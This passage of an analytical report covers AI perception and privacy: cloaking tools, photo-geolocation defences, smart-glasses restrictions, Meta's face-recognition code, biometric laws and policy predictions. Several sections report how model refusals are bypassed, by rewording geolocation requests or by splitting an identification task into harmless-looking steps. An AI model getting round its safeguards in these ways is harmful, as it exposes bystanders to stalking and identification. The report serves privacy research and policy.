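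More training data doesn't necessarily fix this. People usually create the data by labelling pictures of strangers with the emotion they think they see, so the software learns to repeat their guesses. Software might do better if it also used the person's words and situation, as friends do. Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from its face analysis service in 2022, partly because experts do not agree on what an emotion is. An unreliable system can still harm people if an employer or a border guard relies on its results.

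### Why cloaked photographs stopped working

Since AI perception works on ordinary files, people have tried to protect themselves by altering the files. Image cloaking changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice much, but enough to make a neural network produce a misleading template. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program that cloaked people's pictures before they posted them. The researchers hoped that a company that copied the pictures and trained its software on them would fail to recognise the same people elsewhere. A similar tool, LowKey, followed in 2021.

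Fawkes worked well at first. Its developers reported that it protected people at least 95 percent of the time and fooled commercial services from Microsoft and Amazon. People downloaded it more than 500,000 times. In early 2021, however, its developers found that a change to Microsoft's service had made Fawkes less effective, and they had to release a new version.

The new version could not help people who had already posted pictures cloaked with the old one. Later in 2021, Evani Radiya-Dixit, Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr showed that cloaking in general has this problem. They tested pictures cloaked with Fawkes and LowKey against face recognition models released after those tools, and the cloaks largely failed. Software trained on examples of cloaked pictures could also learn to recognize the people in them.

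A cloak has to work against every model that anyone will ever run on the picture, but its design is fixed when the picture goes online. A company that has saved the picture can wait for better software. Nobody can update the copies that strangers have already made, whereas phone carriers could replace a weak cipher and OnePlus could update a camera that saw through clothes.

Cloaking also relies on the person who posts the picture to do it, so a bystander in the background of someone else's holiday photograph cannot cloak it.

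### Hiding where a photograph was taken

AI companies train some models to refuse to say where a private photograph was taken. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reworded requests could get the tested models to answer every time. An attacker can also use an open-weight model that does not refuse. Researchers have therefore developed several ways to alter the picture itself.

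Wang and colleagues use an image generator to make subtle changes to a picture that disrupt a model's ability to infer where it was taken. They tested the method on five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models placed fewer than 5 percent of the altered pictures within a kilometre of the true location. The protection also survived common image processing and attempts to clean up the picture. By default, most of the visible clues remain, so a future model might read them despite the changes, as newer face recognition models did with faces altered by Fawkes. An optional setting replaces the clues.

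*GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies more on that second approach. Its program looks for small details that give away a location, edits them out, and adds an invisible disturbance if necessary. It then checks whether it can still locate the picture, and keeps editing until it can't. In one example, the most revealing clue was a small sign in Khmer script, which pointed to Cambodia.

In tests with several models and search methods, GeoCloak reduced the share of pictures that attackers could place in the right city from 41.2 percent to 9.9 percent. The better of two earlier defences reduced it to 19.7 percent. Wu and colleagues built the program with Gemini 2.5 Pro and also tested it on a later, stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model found the right city for 51.3 percent of the original pictures and 13.8 percent of the protected ones. They report that the protection also held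 when attackers adapted to it, including by training a model on protected pictures.

That is a much tougher test than Fawkes faced when it came out. Wu and colleagues left out pictures dominated by a famous landmark, because people who post them usually want to show where they are. Protecting a picture takes about eight minutes and costs 32 cents, and the user has to enter the true location. Anyone who runs the program with a commercial model is therefore giving an AI company the location they want to hide, though the program also works with models on the user's own computer.

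*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) lets users choose which clues to a picture's location to remove. It reduced the share of pictures that Gemini 3.1 Pro could locate to within half a kilometre from 40.2 percent to 14.6 percent. Having a commercial image generator edit the pictures reduced the share to 17.4 percent, so the specialised program added fairly little on this measure, though it also showed users which details had given them away. Jin and colleagues designed it to account for attackers who know about the program. In a study with 25 people, 71 percent of responses favoured the edited picture over the original, but only about half of the participants said they would use the program for everyday sharing.

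Editing out a clue should protect a photo for longer than cloaking, because no future model can read a sign that has been removed. But a better model may still find clues that today's models overlook, such as the shape of a kerb or a type of grass. Editing also means the picture is no longer a true record of the place, which matters little for a selfie but would ruin a news photograph.

### Disguising what people write

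Stylometry, the study of writing style, identifies authors by habits such as how often they use common words. *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026) tested four ways of disguising these habits. Inserting invisible characters, lookalike letters and alternative spellings worked better than translating a text into other languages and back, paraphrasing it, or having a small AI model rewrite it in another person's voice.

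Dilworth's experiment is weak evidence that people can hide their authorship from AI. Dilworth altered a single essay, compared it with eight texts by three authors, and used established statistical software to identify the writer. Invisible characters confuse a program that counts words, but the text looks the same to a human reader. Dilworth concedes that a website could neutralise them with ordinary text cleaning.

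Disguising one's writing style would also do little against the system that Lermen and colleagues tested, because the system relies mainly on what people say. Someone who mentions a rare job, a small town and an unusual pet is just as easy to find after an AI model rewrites every sentence. Software can remove such details too, but Lermen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found people could still be identified from texts without explicit identifiers.

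Websites could make large-scale searches harder by limiting how quickly anyone can download posts. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block misuse of their models, because much of it looks like ordinary summarising and searching. The remaining option is for writers to say less about themselves, which is difficult on a forum where people discuss their work, their health or where they live. Saying less now also can't protect what they wrote ten years ago, if someone has kept a copy.

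## How societies are responding to AI perception so far

People can do little on their own to keep AI from recognising them, so most of the response has come from building owners, makers of devices and AI models, and governments. In 2026 much of the argument was about camera glasses. Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica make the most popular ones, which look like ordinary Ray-Bans or Oakleys but have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) puts sales at about seven million pairs in 2025 and roughly nine million in total.

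### House rules for camera glasses

Several British venues moved to restrict Meta's smart glasses in early August 2026. *UK Pubs, Theatres, and Comic-Con Are Writing Meta's Glasses Out* (Kuo, 2026) reports that the restaurateur Jeremy King banned them from his dining rooms, while the private club Soho House and the theatre company ATG said they would ask wearers to take them off. Many cinemas were also introducing restrictions. The Next Web's *Cinemas, schools and ICE are all banning Meta smart glasses* reports that their trade association cited film piracy and customers' privacy.

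News reports can overstate restrictions on smart glasses. PetaPixel's *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (2026) said the pub chain Wetherspoon had banned them outright. A day later, Carey's *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses ‘Ban’ Reports* (2026) reported that the company said it had no policy on smart glasses. Its pubs already forbade customers to record people covertly, whether with glasses or phones.

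A ban on wearing smart glasses is much easier for staff to enforce than a ban on recording with them, because staff don't have to work out whether the camera is on. It is also harder on wearers, since some have their prescription in the lenses and some blind people use the glasses to find out what is in front of them. Carey reports that DEF CON, a hacker conference, banned even prescription versions.

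Courts can enforce the rules for their buildings with penalties. Philadelphia's courts banned all smart eyewear from 30 March 2026 to protect witnesses and jurors from intimidation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly courts will ban all smart eyeglasses starting next week* (2026). In July, New York became the first American state to ban the glasses from its court buildings, and courts across England and Wales followed.

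Businesses set similar rules for Google Glass more than ten years earlier. Google began selling it to testers in 2013 for $1,500. People called wearers "glassholes", and some restaurants turned them away. Engadget's *UK cinemas to ban Google Glass over piracy fears* (2014) reports that British cinemas moved to ban it a week after it went on sale in the UK for £1,000. Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015.

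Google Glass was expensive, odd-looking and not very useful, so those house rules may not have been what ended it. Meta's glasses cost much less, look normal and sell in the millions. A waiter could spot Google Glass from across the room, but has to look closely to tell Meta's glasses from ordinary thick-framed ones.

Much of the anger is about men who use the glasses to film themselves approaching women and then post the videos, which has earned the glasses the name "pervert glasses". Hong (2026), in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, describes a University of Sydney study of more than 350 such videos. The researchers classed the behaviour in 60 percent of the videos as potentially harassing, and women faced derogatory commentary in 43 percent. They also found that the harassment tended to be worse when the recording device seemed better hidden. The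 study can't show how most owners behave, since it covered only videos by people who film these encounters for an audience.

Instagram, which Meta owns, disabled several accounts that had gained millions of followers with videos from the glasses, but millions of people could have seen them by then.

Research on what bystanders think of such devices is limited. In 2014 Tamara Denning and two colleagues interviewed 31 people in cafés who had been near someone wearing augmented reality glasses. Most were indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses differed from other cameras mentioned how subtle they were and how easily they could record. People also cared about what they were doing at the time, and were interested in being asked for permission first. Interviews with 31 café customers cannot establish how common these views are, but they suggest that people object more to certain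 kinds of recording than to the device.

### Lights that show when a camera is on

Meta's glasses have a white light on the front that blinks while the wearer takes a photo or video. Since the second generation, the camera has switched off if something covers the light. Some owners then began altering or destroying the light, so on 7 July 2026 Meta announced an update to disable the camera in that case too, PPC Land (2026) reports. A later update stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through, according to Outlook Business.

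People still sell services to bypass the recording light on Meta's AI glasses. Meta removes listings for these services and says it may sue the sellers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). It has no such control over unbranded copies of the glasses, whose makers may not promise a working light.

Even a light that nobody has tampered with helps only if people notice it and know what it means. Meta defends its choice partly by pointing to the lights on laptop cameras, but people often miss those lights. In a 2015 experiment by Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues, 45 percent of participants noticed the light beside a laptop's camera while working on the computer, but only 5 percent noticed it while doing a task on paper in front of the laptop. A bystander in a busy pub is probably more like the second group. Irish and Italian regulators asked Facebook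 in 2021 to show that the light on its first camera glasses worked, and Meta has since launched a campaign to explain the light.

Meta rejects a shutter sound like the one on Japanese phones, saying that a sound loud enough for everyone nearby to hear would be impractical. The objection is reasonable for a device that people may use dozens of times a day, but the lack of a sound leaves blind bystanders with no warning.

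The light also may not turn on every time the camera is used. Biometric Update points out that Meta promises the light for photos and videos taken "for your gallery", which is narrower than the company's general claims about privacy. The Financial Times reported in July that Meta was testing glasses that would record sound continuously and take a picture every few seconds, so the wearer could later ask the AI about what they had seen. It also reported that executives had discussed leaving the light off while the glasses did this. The wearer would not be able to see the pictures, so they would never reach a gallery. Meta did not comment on the prototype, and the plans could change.

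The sociologist Yves Jeanrenaud built Nearby Glasses, a free app that can warn people when smart glasses are close by. It looks for Bluetooth signals from the glasses but cannot detect whether anyone is filming. People had downloaded it more than 100,000 times by August. Jeanrenaud says the approach is imperfect and probably always will be.

### What AI models refuse to do

AI companies can also limit what their software will do. In September 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could interpret pictures but was trained not to name people from their faces. In the company's own tests, the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to do so. Anthropic tells customers that its Claude models will not name people in pictures. These refusals disadvantage blind users, some of whom had been using an early version of OpenAI's model to learn what people around them looked like.

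Refusals to give locations are much less consistent. After users began testing OpenAI's o3 model on holiday photos in April 2025, the company said that working out locations could help in emergencies, and that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information. But a picture of a street doesn't show whether the person asking is a rescuer or a stalker. Wang and colleagues also found that rewording a request can be enough to get past a refusal.

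OpenAI's 98 percent also comes from a test that the company designed, and a high refusal rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how the model responds to someone who keeps trying. People refused by one company's model can still use an open-weight model or a public face search website such as PimEyes. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's glasses to such a website and an AI model, and showed that they could learn strangers' names within moments of meeting them. They did not release their program.

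Refusals therefore mostly stop people who are merely curious. That is still useful, because hundreds of millions of people have a chatbot on their phone and very few would build what the students built.

### The NameTag code

Meta had given up face recognition once before, in 2021, when it shut down the system that suggested names for people in Facebook photographs and deleted more than a billion face templates, according to Digital Trends.

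In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its smart glasses, perhaps that year, in a feature called Name Tag. TechCentral.ie's *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses* (2026) explains that one option was to identify people the wearer already knew through Facebook or Instagram. The Times also quoted a 2025 internal document that proposed launching the feature while likely critics were busy with other concerns. The privacy group EPIC urged regulators to keep it off the market, and in March three US senators wrote to Meta demanding details.

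On 4 June WIRED reported that much of the system was already on people's phones. Its reporters had examined the Meta AI app, which owners use with their glasses, and found that Meta had been adding the components through routine updates since January. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, or over five times for each pair of glasses, because it also works as a chatbot.

SmarterArticles describes three AI models that worked in sequence. The first found faces in the picture, the second cropped them, and the third turned each into a template of 2,048 numbers. The app could then compare the template with others on the phone. If it found no match, it kept the cropped face and template for later.

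*Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that the feature was not switched on and that ordinary users never had access to it. A Meta spokesman called it "purely exploratory" and said the company had made no final decision. The next day Meta removed the code and denied that the timing had anything to do with WIRED, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had campaigned against the feature, declared victory.

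The victory may be temporary. In July Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring face identification. In an interview reported by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, he said that blind users most often asked to know who was in the room, and that veterans with brain injuries had asked for help remembering whom they were talking to. He said these users wanted to recognise people they knew, and were not asking for a central database of everyone's face.

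This is a good case for a narrow version of the feature, in which friends agree to let the wearer's glasses recognise them, but a weaker defence of the code that WIRED described. The software must scan every face in the room to recognise a friend, but it need not keep the strangers' templates afterwards. Bystanders would have no way to check which version a stranger was wearing, and Meta could later widen the feature with an update.

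The episode shows that publicity can make a company back down within a day, at least when no users would miss the feature. Critics learned of the code only because reporters analyzed the app.

### What is law and what is only a proposal

News reports often list bans, bills and rumours together. The main measures had reached very different stages by late 2026.

| Measure | Status | Whom it restricts |
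|---|---|---|
| EU ban on building face databases by indiscriminate copying | In force since February 2025 | Companies and public bodies |
| EU limits on live face recognition in public places | In force since February 2025 | Police |
| Illinois consent rule for face templates | In force since 2008 | Companies and private people |
| New York ban on smart glasses in court buildings | In force since July 2026 | Visitors |
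| Norwegian ban on AI glasses in some public places | Government proposal, October 2026 | Wearers |
| California penalties for secret recording with smart glasses | Vetoed around the end of September 2026 | Wearers |
| European data protection rules for smart glasses | Reported to be in preparation | Not yet known |
| British ban on selling smart glasses | Public petition | Sellers |

Norway's proposed temporary ban is the broadest of the new measures on smart glasses. ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026) reports that it could cover health clinics, gyms with changing rooms, schools and playgrounds, and perhaps also parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres. Private use would remain legal, and the government is considering exceptions for vulnerable groups. Telecompaper's *Norwegian govt plans interim ban on AI glasses in certain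 public places* reports that a group of experts would meanwhile advise on permanent rules. The ban would be easiest to enforce in gyms and hardest on beaches, like the one where Bradley's policemen had to look for Kodaks in 1891. Kimery (2026) reports in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* that Australia has also moved to restrict the glasses.

The EU's AI Act restricts software rather than camera glasses. It bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans software that infers emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public only to look for certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow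 it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

Police searches of recorded footage are classed as a "high-risk" use of AI and face looser rules. Most of the duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not suspend the bans.

A private person wearing smart glasses largely falls outside the EU's AI Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The EU's general data protection law has a similar exemption, but courts read it narrowly. In 2014 the EU's highest court held that it did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Someone who posts videos of strangers online can't expect to be covered either. The data protection law therefore formally applies to many wearers, but to enforce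 it a regulator has to find them, and the people they film may never know they were filmed.

### Illinois and Clearview

The American law with the most practical effect on face recognition is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a private company or person to give written notice and get consent before collecting a template of someone's face. Victims can sue for $1,000, or for $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, and the state's highest court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any further harm. The law is enforced through lawsuits, and no official grants or refuses permission, so it is closer to a norm than to centralized control.

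Payouts become large when a company has scanned millions of faces. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging system, which it shut down in 2021. In 2024 Illinois legislators limited victims to one payment each, after the state's highest court allowed them to claim for every scan.

It is less clear whether the law would stop a feature like NameTag. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court dismissed a claim against Apple over face templates that stayed on customers' own phones, because Apple did not possess or control them. Meta could make the same argument about templates stored on the wearer's phone. The wearer would then need the bystander's consent, since the law also covers individuals, but few bystanders would sue a stranger for $1,000.

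Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of pictures from websites and sold police a search engine for finding people by their faces. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under the Illinois law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to permanently stop giving most private companies or individuals in the United States access to its database, and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. It could still sell to other police forces and the federal government. In 2025 a judge approved a second settlement, which gave the people in the pictures a 23 percent stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million, and their compensation will be larger if Clearview does well.

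European regulators have fined Clearview more than €90 million, including €30.5 million from the Dutch authority in 2024. The company has no office in the EU and denies that European law applies to it. France fined it again in 2023 for failing to comply with its first decision. Illinois had more effect on the company, with much less money at stake, because its law applied in the country where Clearview had its office and customers.

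### Whether existing laws are enough

In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues that new rules for the glasses are premature. Ambrose sees the calls for bans as another round of the privacy panic cycle and points out that anyone can already stream video from a phone with no warning light. Ambrose also notes that all 50 states have laws on recording conversations, hospitals have privacy rules, and New York's courts restrict filming with both phones and glasses. Ambrose suggests that legislators could address tampering with the glasses through laws like those against radar jammers and number-plate covers, and could better protect people's data with a general federal privacy law.

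Ambrose is right that a rule against secret filming in a changing room shouldn't depend on whether the camera is in a phone or a pair of glasses, and voyeurism laws already work this way. But the laws on recording conversations restrict less than their number suggests. In most states, one participant's consent is enough, so a man may record his own conversation with a woman he approaches in the street. These laws also don't cover identifying a stranger from a face. The last two recommendations would need new legislation, which weakens the claim in the title.

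Critics of the comparison with phones reply that glasses are harder for bystanders to notice. Gene Kang, a lawyer whom Hong interviewed, notes that people know when someone holds a phone up to their face and may imply consent by not objecting, whereas someone who hasn't noticed a pair of glasses hasn't consented. virtual.reality.news adds that a person eating lunch near a wearer has no practical way to refuse to be recorded, find out what the glasses recorded, or object to where the recording goes.

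The critics have the better argument about face recognition, where most American states have no rule comparable to Illinois's. For ordinary filming, Ambrose's approach seems more sensible than a ban on sales, provided somebody enforces the existing laws. Around the end of September, California's governor vetoed a bill to penalise people who used the glasses to secretly record others in changing rooms, doctors' offices and similar places. That leaves the state's older laws, and it is not yet clear how well they will work.

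### Police and immigration agents

While venues and legislators restricted private wearers, governments expanded their own use of face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about three million faces with live cameras in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests as a result. The force counted ten false alerts, about one per 300,000 faces, though eight of the ten involved Black people. In January 2026 the British government announced that it would increase the number of vans with these cameras from ten to 50. Britain had no law specifically for the technology, and ministers were still consulting on one.

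US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares the face with government photographs, including those taken at border crossings. According to a government document that 404 Media published in 2025, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago sued over the practice in January 2026, saying that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. They could not rely on Illinois's biometric law, because it does not apply to government agencies.

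ICE signed a $3.75 million contract with Clearview in September 2025, which Clearview's 2022 settlement allowed. ICE is also among the organisations that have banned Meta's glasses, according to The Next Web.

Some American cities and states limit police use of face recognition. San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019, and a number of other cities followed, though a few later loosened or lifted their bans. Detroit's police agreed in 2024 not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone. They had arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, for a theft someone else committed. A few states require a warrant or restrict searches to serious crimes, but no federal statute does.

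Europe's stricter rules also depend on governments' willingness to follow them. In March 2025, a month after the AI Act's bans took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches, where attendance is a minor offence. Legal experts argued that this broke the act. Organisers held the Budapest march that June anyway, and well over 100,000 people came.

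## What the earlier cases predict for AI perception

The five factors from the earlier cases point to different responses to four uses of AI perception: naming strangers with camera glasses, locating photographs, linking pseudonymous writing to its author, and sensing people by Wi-Fi. The table gives a prediction for each use through 2029. The percentages are rough judgments, because six earlier cases are too few for calculating odds.

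| Capability | Closest earlier case | Predicted response | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming strangers with camera glasses | Wiretap | Centralized control: police can search large face galleries and ordinary wearers can't | 65% | A major maker's glasses name strangers without their consent and stay on sale in the US or EU for a year |
| Locating photographs | Telephoto lens | Norms, backed by stalking and harassment laws | 85% | The US or EU bans or licenses the service, or a large social network removes location clues by default |
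| Linking pseudonymous writing | Radio scanner, before digital phones | Norms against exposing people, and more cautious writers | 80% | A tool lets people post in public and still defeats AI models released a year later |
| Wi-Fi sensing by outsiders | Radio scanner, after digital phones | Hardening through technical standards | 60% | Most new phones and routers still send readable signal reports by default |

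### Faces and the wiretap

The wiretap is a better guide to face recognition than the hand camera, although a face, unlike a phone call, can't be encrypted. A private wiretapper needed access to the telephone company's wires, and someone wearing camera glasses can't name a stranger without access to somebody's collection of labelled faces. Governments want both tools for themselves. Few private people have a good reason to name strangers, and software that recognised only consenting friends would meet most of the needs that blind users have described.

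Clearview's 2022 settlement already resembles the predicted outcome, since it closed the company's face database to most private American customers but left it open to most police. The best evidence against the prediction is PimEyes, which has let the public search for faces for years. The predicted outcome could also take decades to arrive, as 73 years passed between the first state bans on telephone taps and an effective federal law. A Meta feature that recognized only a user's friends would not count against the prediction, but one that searched public Instagram profiles would.

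### Photographs and the long lens

Working out where a photograph was taken resembles using a telephoto lens in that the target doesn't notice and the technique has many harmless uses. Journalists locate war footage to check that it is authentic. Since 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, has asked the public to recognise objects and places in the backgrounds of child abuse images, a task that AI could speed up. No legislature seriously considered restricting long lenses, and a ban on locating photographs also looks unlikely.

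Hardening is more plausible against AI perception than it was against the camera, because a few social networks carry most of the pictures people post and could edit out clues to location for everyone. At GeoCloak's price of 32 cents a picture, a network receiving 100 million pictures a day would pay $32 million a day. If the price fell a hundredfold, a large network could afford it. The network would still have little reason of its own to try, and it would have to persuade users to accept altered photographs.

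### Writing that strangers are meant to read

Linking pseudonymous accounts resembles listening to cellular calls in the early 1990s. Both can be done at home and leave no trace for the victim to find, so a ban on linking accounts would be very hard to enforce. Encryption eventually protected callers, but it can't protect posts on a public forum, because they are meant for anyone to read.

Lermen and colleagues point out that earlier research found withholding "anonymized" tables of personal data to be the only generally effective way to protect them. Forums can't withhold their posts, because the posts are what people come for. Lermen and colleagues conclude that people's expectations, platforms' policies and the norms around pseudonymous writing all need rethinking.

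Websites can make bulk copying harder, and some have a commercial reason to. Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its posts in 2023, largely because AI companies were training on them for free. This is the closest parallel to a carrier improving its signal, but archives of older posts were already circulating.

Norms will probably restrain people who publish a name, as they restrained newspapers and advertisers. They will do much less to restrain an employer who links an applicant to an old account, reads about an illness and rejects the applicant without saying why. So it is safer to predict that hardening will fail here than that norms will succeed.

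### Wi-Fi and the scanner

Wi-Fi sensing has the closest match among the earlier cases, because a standards body controls the signal. *BFId*, a Karlsruhe study (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025), showed that anyone in range can use ordinary equipment to record the unencrypted signal reports that help a router aim its beam. Software could recognise people from these reports, and sending them less often did little to prevent it. The researchers urged the standards body to add effective protection or abandon beam-aiming.

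The IEEE 802.11 Working Group, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, published an amendment supporting Wi-Fi sensing in September 2025 and one on privacy in October 2026. *11bi D1.0 editorial comments* (Huang, 2025) lists encryption of the signal reports among the privacy amendment's features.

An early draft, *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames* (Huang, Alexander and colleagues, 2022), made this encryption optional. Reports stayed readable unless both devices supported it, in which case the sender had to encrypt them and the receiver had to discard any that arrived unencrypted. A likely reason is that, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99 percent accuracy* notes, encryption could stop existing devices from working with new ones. Much like a caller who kept an analog phone, a household with a new router and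 an old laptop is still exposed if the published standard kept this rule.

Encrypting the reports also blocks only one way of sensing people. Every Wi-Fi transmission begins with a fixed pattern that all receivers know, so an eavesdropper can measure how the room has distorted it even if the message that follows is encrypted. This requires modified software on particular chips. In the Karlsruhe tests, the same recognition program was 82 percent accurate with these measurements, compared with 99.5 percent with the reports.

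Engineers are working on other defences. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) describes adding random noise to the reports, which puts a mathematical limit on how much each one reveals while still letting the router aim its beam. *Path to Diversity* (2026) suggests disturbing the beam itself or using "friendly jamming" to spoil an eavesdropper's measurements. It also warns that newer access points could become programmable sensors, which an attacker could aim through walls.

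None of this protects people from whoever runs the router, who can read the reports and may want to use them. In *IEEE 802.11bf*, Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues describe uses such as detecting whether someone is present, monitoring smart buildings and checking people's health remotely. *SoK* (2025) explains that the sensing amendment makes the data readable across different manufacturers' devices, so such services will be easier for companies to build.

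The prediction in the table therefore applies only to outsiders, such as a neighbour or someone parked in the street. For a landlord or an internet provider, Naperville's smart meters are a better guide than the scanner, because residents could not refuse the meters and had to rely on the city's promises about the data.

### What is different this time

Norms against a sensor depend on people noticing something they can object to, and AI perception often gives bystanders nothing to notice. A study of another hidden sensor, *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues, 2026), suggests how people react. It surveyed the views of 48 residents of London and Hampshire on a technique that turns buried fibre-optic cables into vibration sensors. All of them lived near such a cable. They worried about hacking, constant monitoring and misuse by the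 state, but many seemed to feel they had no say, and they often gave surveillance low priority as a research topic.

The researchers suspected fatigue, though they noted that some participants thought voting for surveillance research meant voting for more surveillance. In the final vote, more people chose questions about governance and cost than any other subject. So people can form demands about a sensor they can't see, but these participants had spent 11 hours learning about it in workshops, and passers-by get no such introduction.

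AI perception also works on old data, so better protection for new pictures and posts does not protect those already online. Digital phones, by contrast, ended casual listening to other people's calls because old scanners could not pick up the new ones.

AI perception also has no single device to ban. Congress could define a forbidden scanner by the frequencies it received, but a model that works out where a photograph was taken may also identify plants or describe a street to a blind person. Requests that misuse a model can also look innocent. Lermen and colleagues describe how an earlier researcher, Li, got past a model's safeguards by splitting the job of identifying interviewed scientists into harmless-looking steps, and identified six of 24.

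Finally, software spreads faster than hardware did. The Brownie came 12 years after the first Kodak. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, which is the measure closest to AI perception. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the leading models within a year.

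When Congress banned cellular scanners in 1992, it gave manufacturers until April 1994 to comply. If open-weight AI models keep catching up to the leading models at the present pace, a capability that only a few companies had when a law passed could be on home computers before a similar deadline arrived. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

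### The chokepoints that remain

Some points of control remain even with open-weight models, because most people use a model that a company hosts, get their apps from Apple or Google, and buy their glasses from a few manufacturers. These companies can act much faster than a legislature. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, on the day the Justice Department demanded it. The removal also shows that governments may use these points of control to protect themselves.

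How much these chokepoints matter depends on what the software needs besides a model. To name a face, it needs a gallery of identified faces, which is expensive to collect on a large scale and easy for regulators to find. To locate a photograph or link two accounts, a capable model may need only its own training and the public web. Control over hosted models will therefore stop many casual users from locating photographs or linking accounts, but few determined ones. Wi-Fi sensing is an intermediate case, because chip makers and standards bodies can change new equipment but not what is already in people's homes.

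The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that controlling the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and was enforceable to some extent only because the weapons need enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI perception is a face gallery, but it is harder to control because a thief can copy it without depriving the owner of it.

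### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread instead of trying to contain them indefinitely. She distinguishes rules for the most advanced systems at any given time from rules for a fixed capability. The most advanced systems keep getting more expensive to build, so governments need to watch only a few companies. But any particular capability quickly gets cheaper once someone has achieved it, so a government trying to contain it must watch more and more people, which makes its efforts more intrusive and less effective.

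Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". Society can use this time to build defences. Modest delays in releasing models and better forecasts of what they will soon be able to do could both lengthen it. Toner is writing about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but falling costs create the same problem for AI perception.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-3 as an example of how fast costs fall. Training it took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it when it happens, and remedying the damage. For example, strong stalking laws might deter a stalker from using a woman's photographs to find her home. If he finds the address,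 a secure entrance might keep him out, and if he gets in, police protection and help with moving could limit the harm.

This approach is attractive mainly because it works even if the stalker uses a foreign or open-weight model. It also leaves the model available to people who use it harmlessly. But it can put much of the burden on potential victims, just as long lenses forced people to build higher walls. Preparation also comes too late for pictures already online.

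Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short or the defences too hard to build. The scanner history suggests that people may also fail to use the time they have. Cellular carriers left calls open to scanners until they had commercial reasons to replace the phones. An adaptation plan needs somebody who will gain from carrying it out or get into trouble for failing to.

Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that limiting access to some AI capabilities will probably become more necessary as models improve. Anderljung is also the senior author of Bernardi and colleagues' paper, which presents adaptation as a complement to such limits. Combining the two makes sense for AI perception if the limits apply to galleries, where they have some chance of working.

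### Restricting databases and sellers

Lawmakers could ban collecting and selling face galleries without having to define a dangerous AI model. A company that sells face searches to the public has to let customers find it, as did the detectives who once advertised wiretaps, so regulators can find it too. Restrictions on companies that sell people's addresses would also make it harder for someone who has learned a person's name to show up at their home.

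The main objection to a law against face-search galleries is that sellers can move abroad, as Clearview's unpaid European fines suggest. Social networks would also still hold large collections of labelled faces for their ordinary business, which a thief or future owner could make searchable. The law would still probably reduce casual use, because most people would not build a gallery themselves. It would do almost nothing to protect pseudonymous writers, who could be identified from posts already online without a separate database.

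### Making watching mutual

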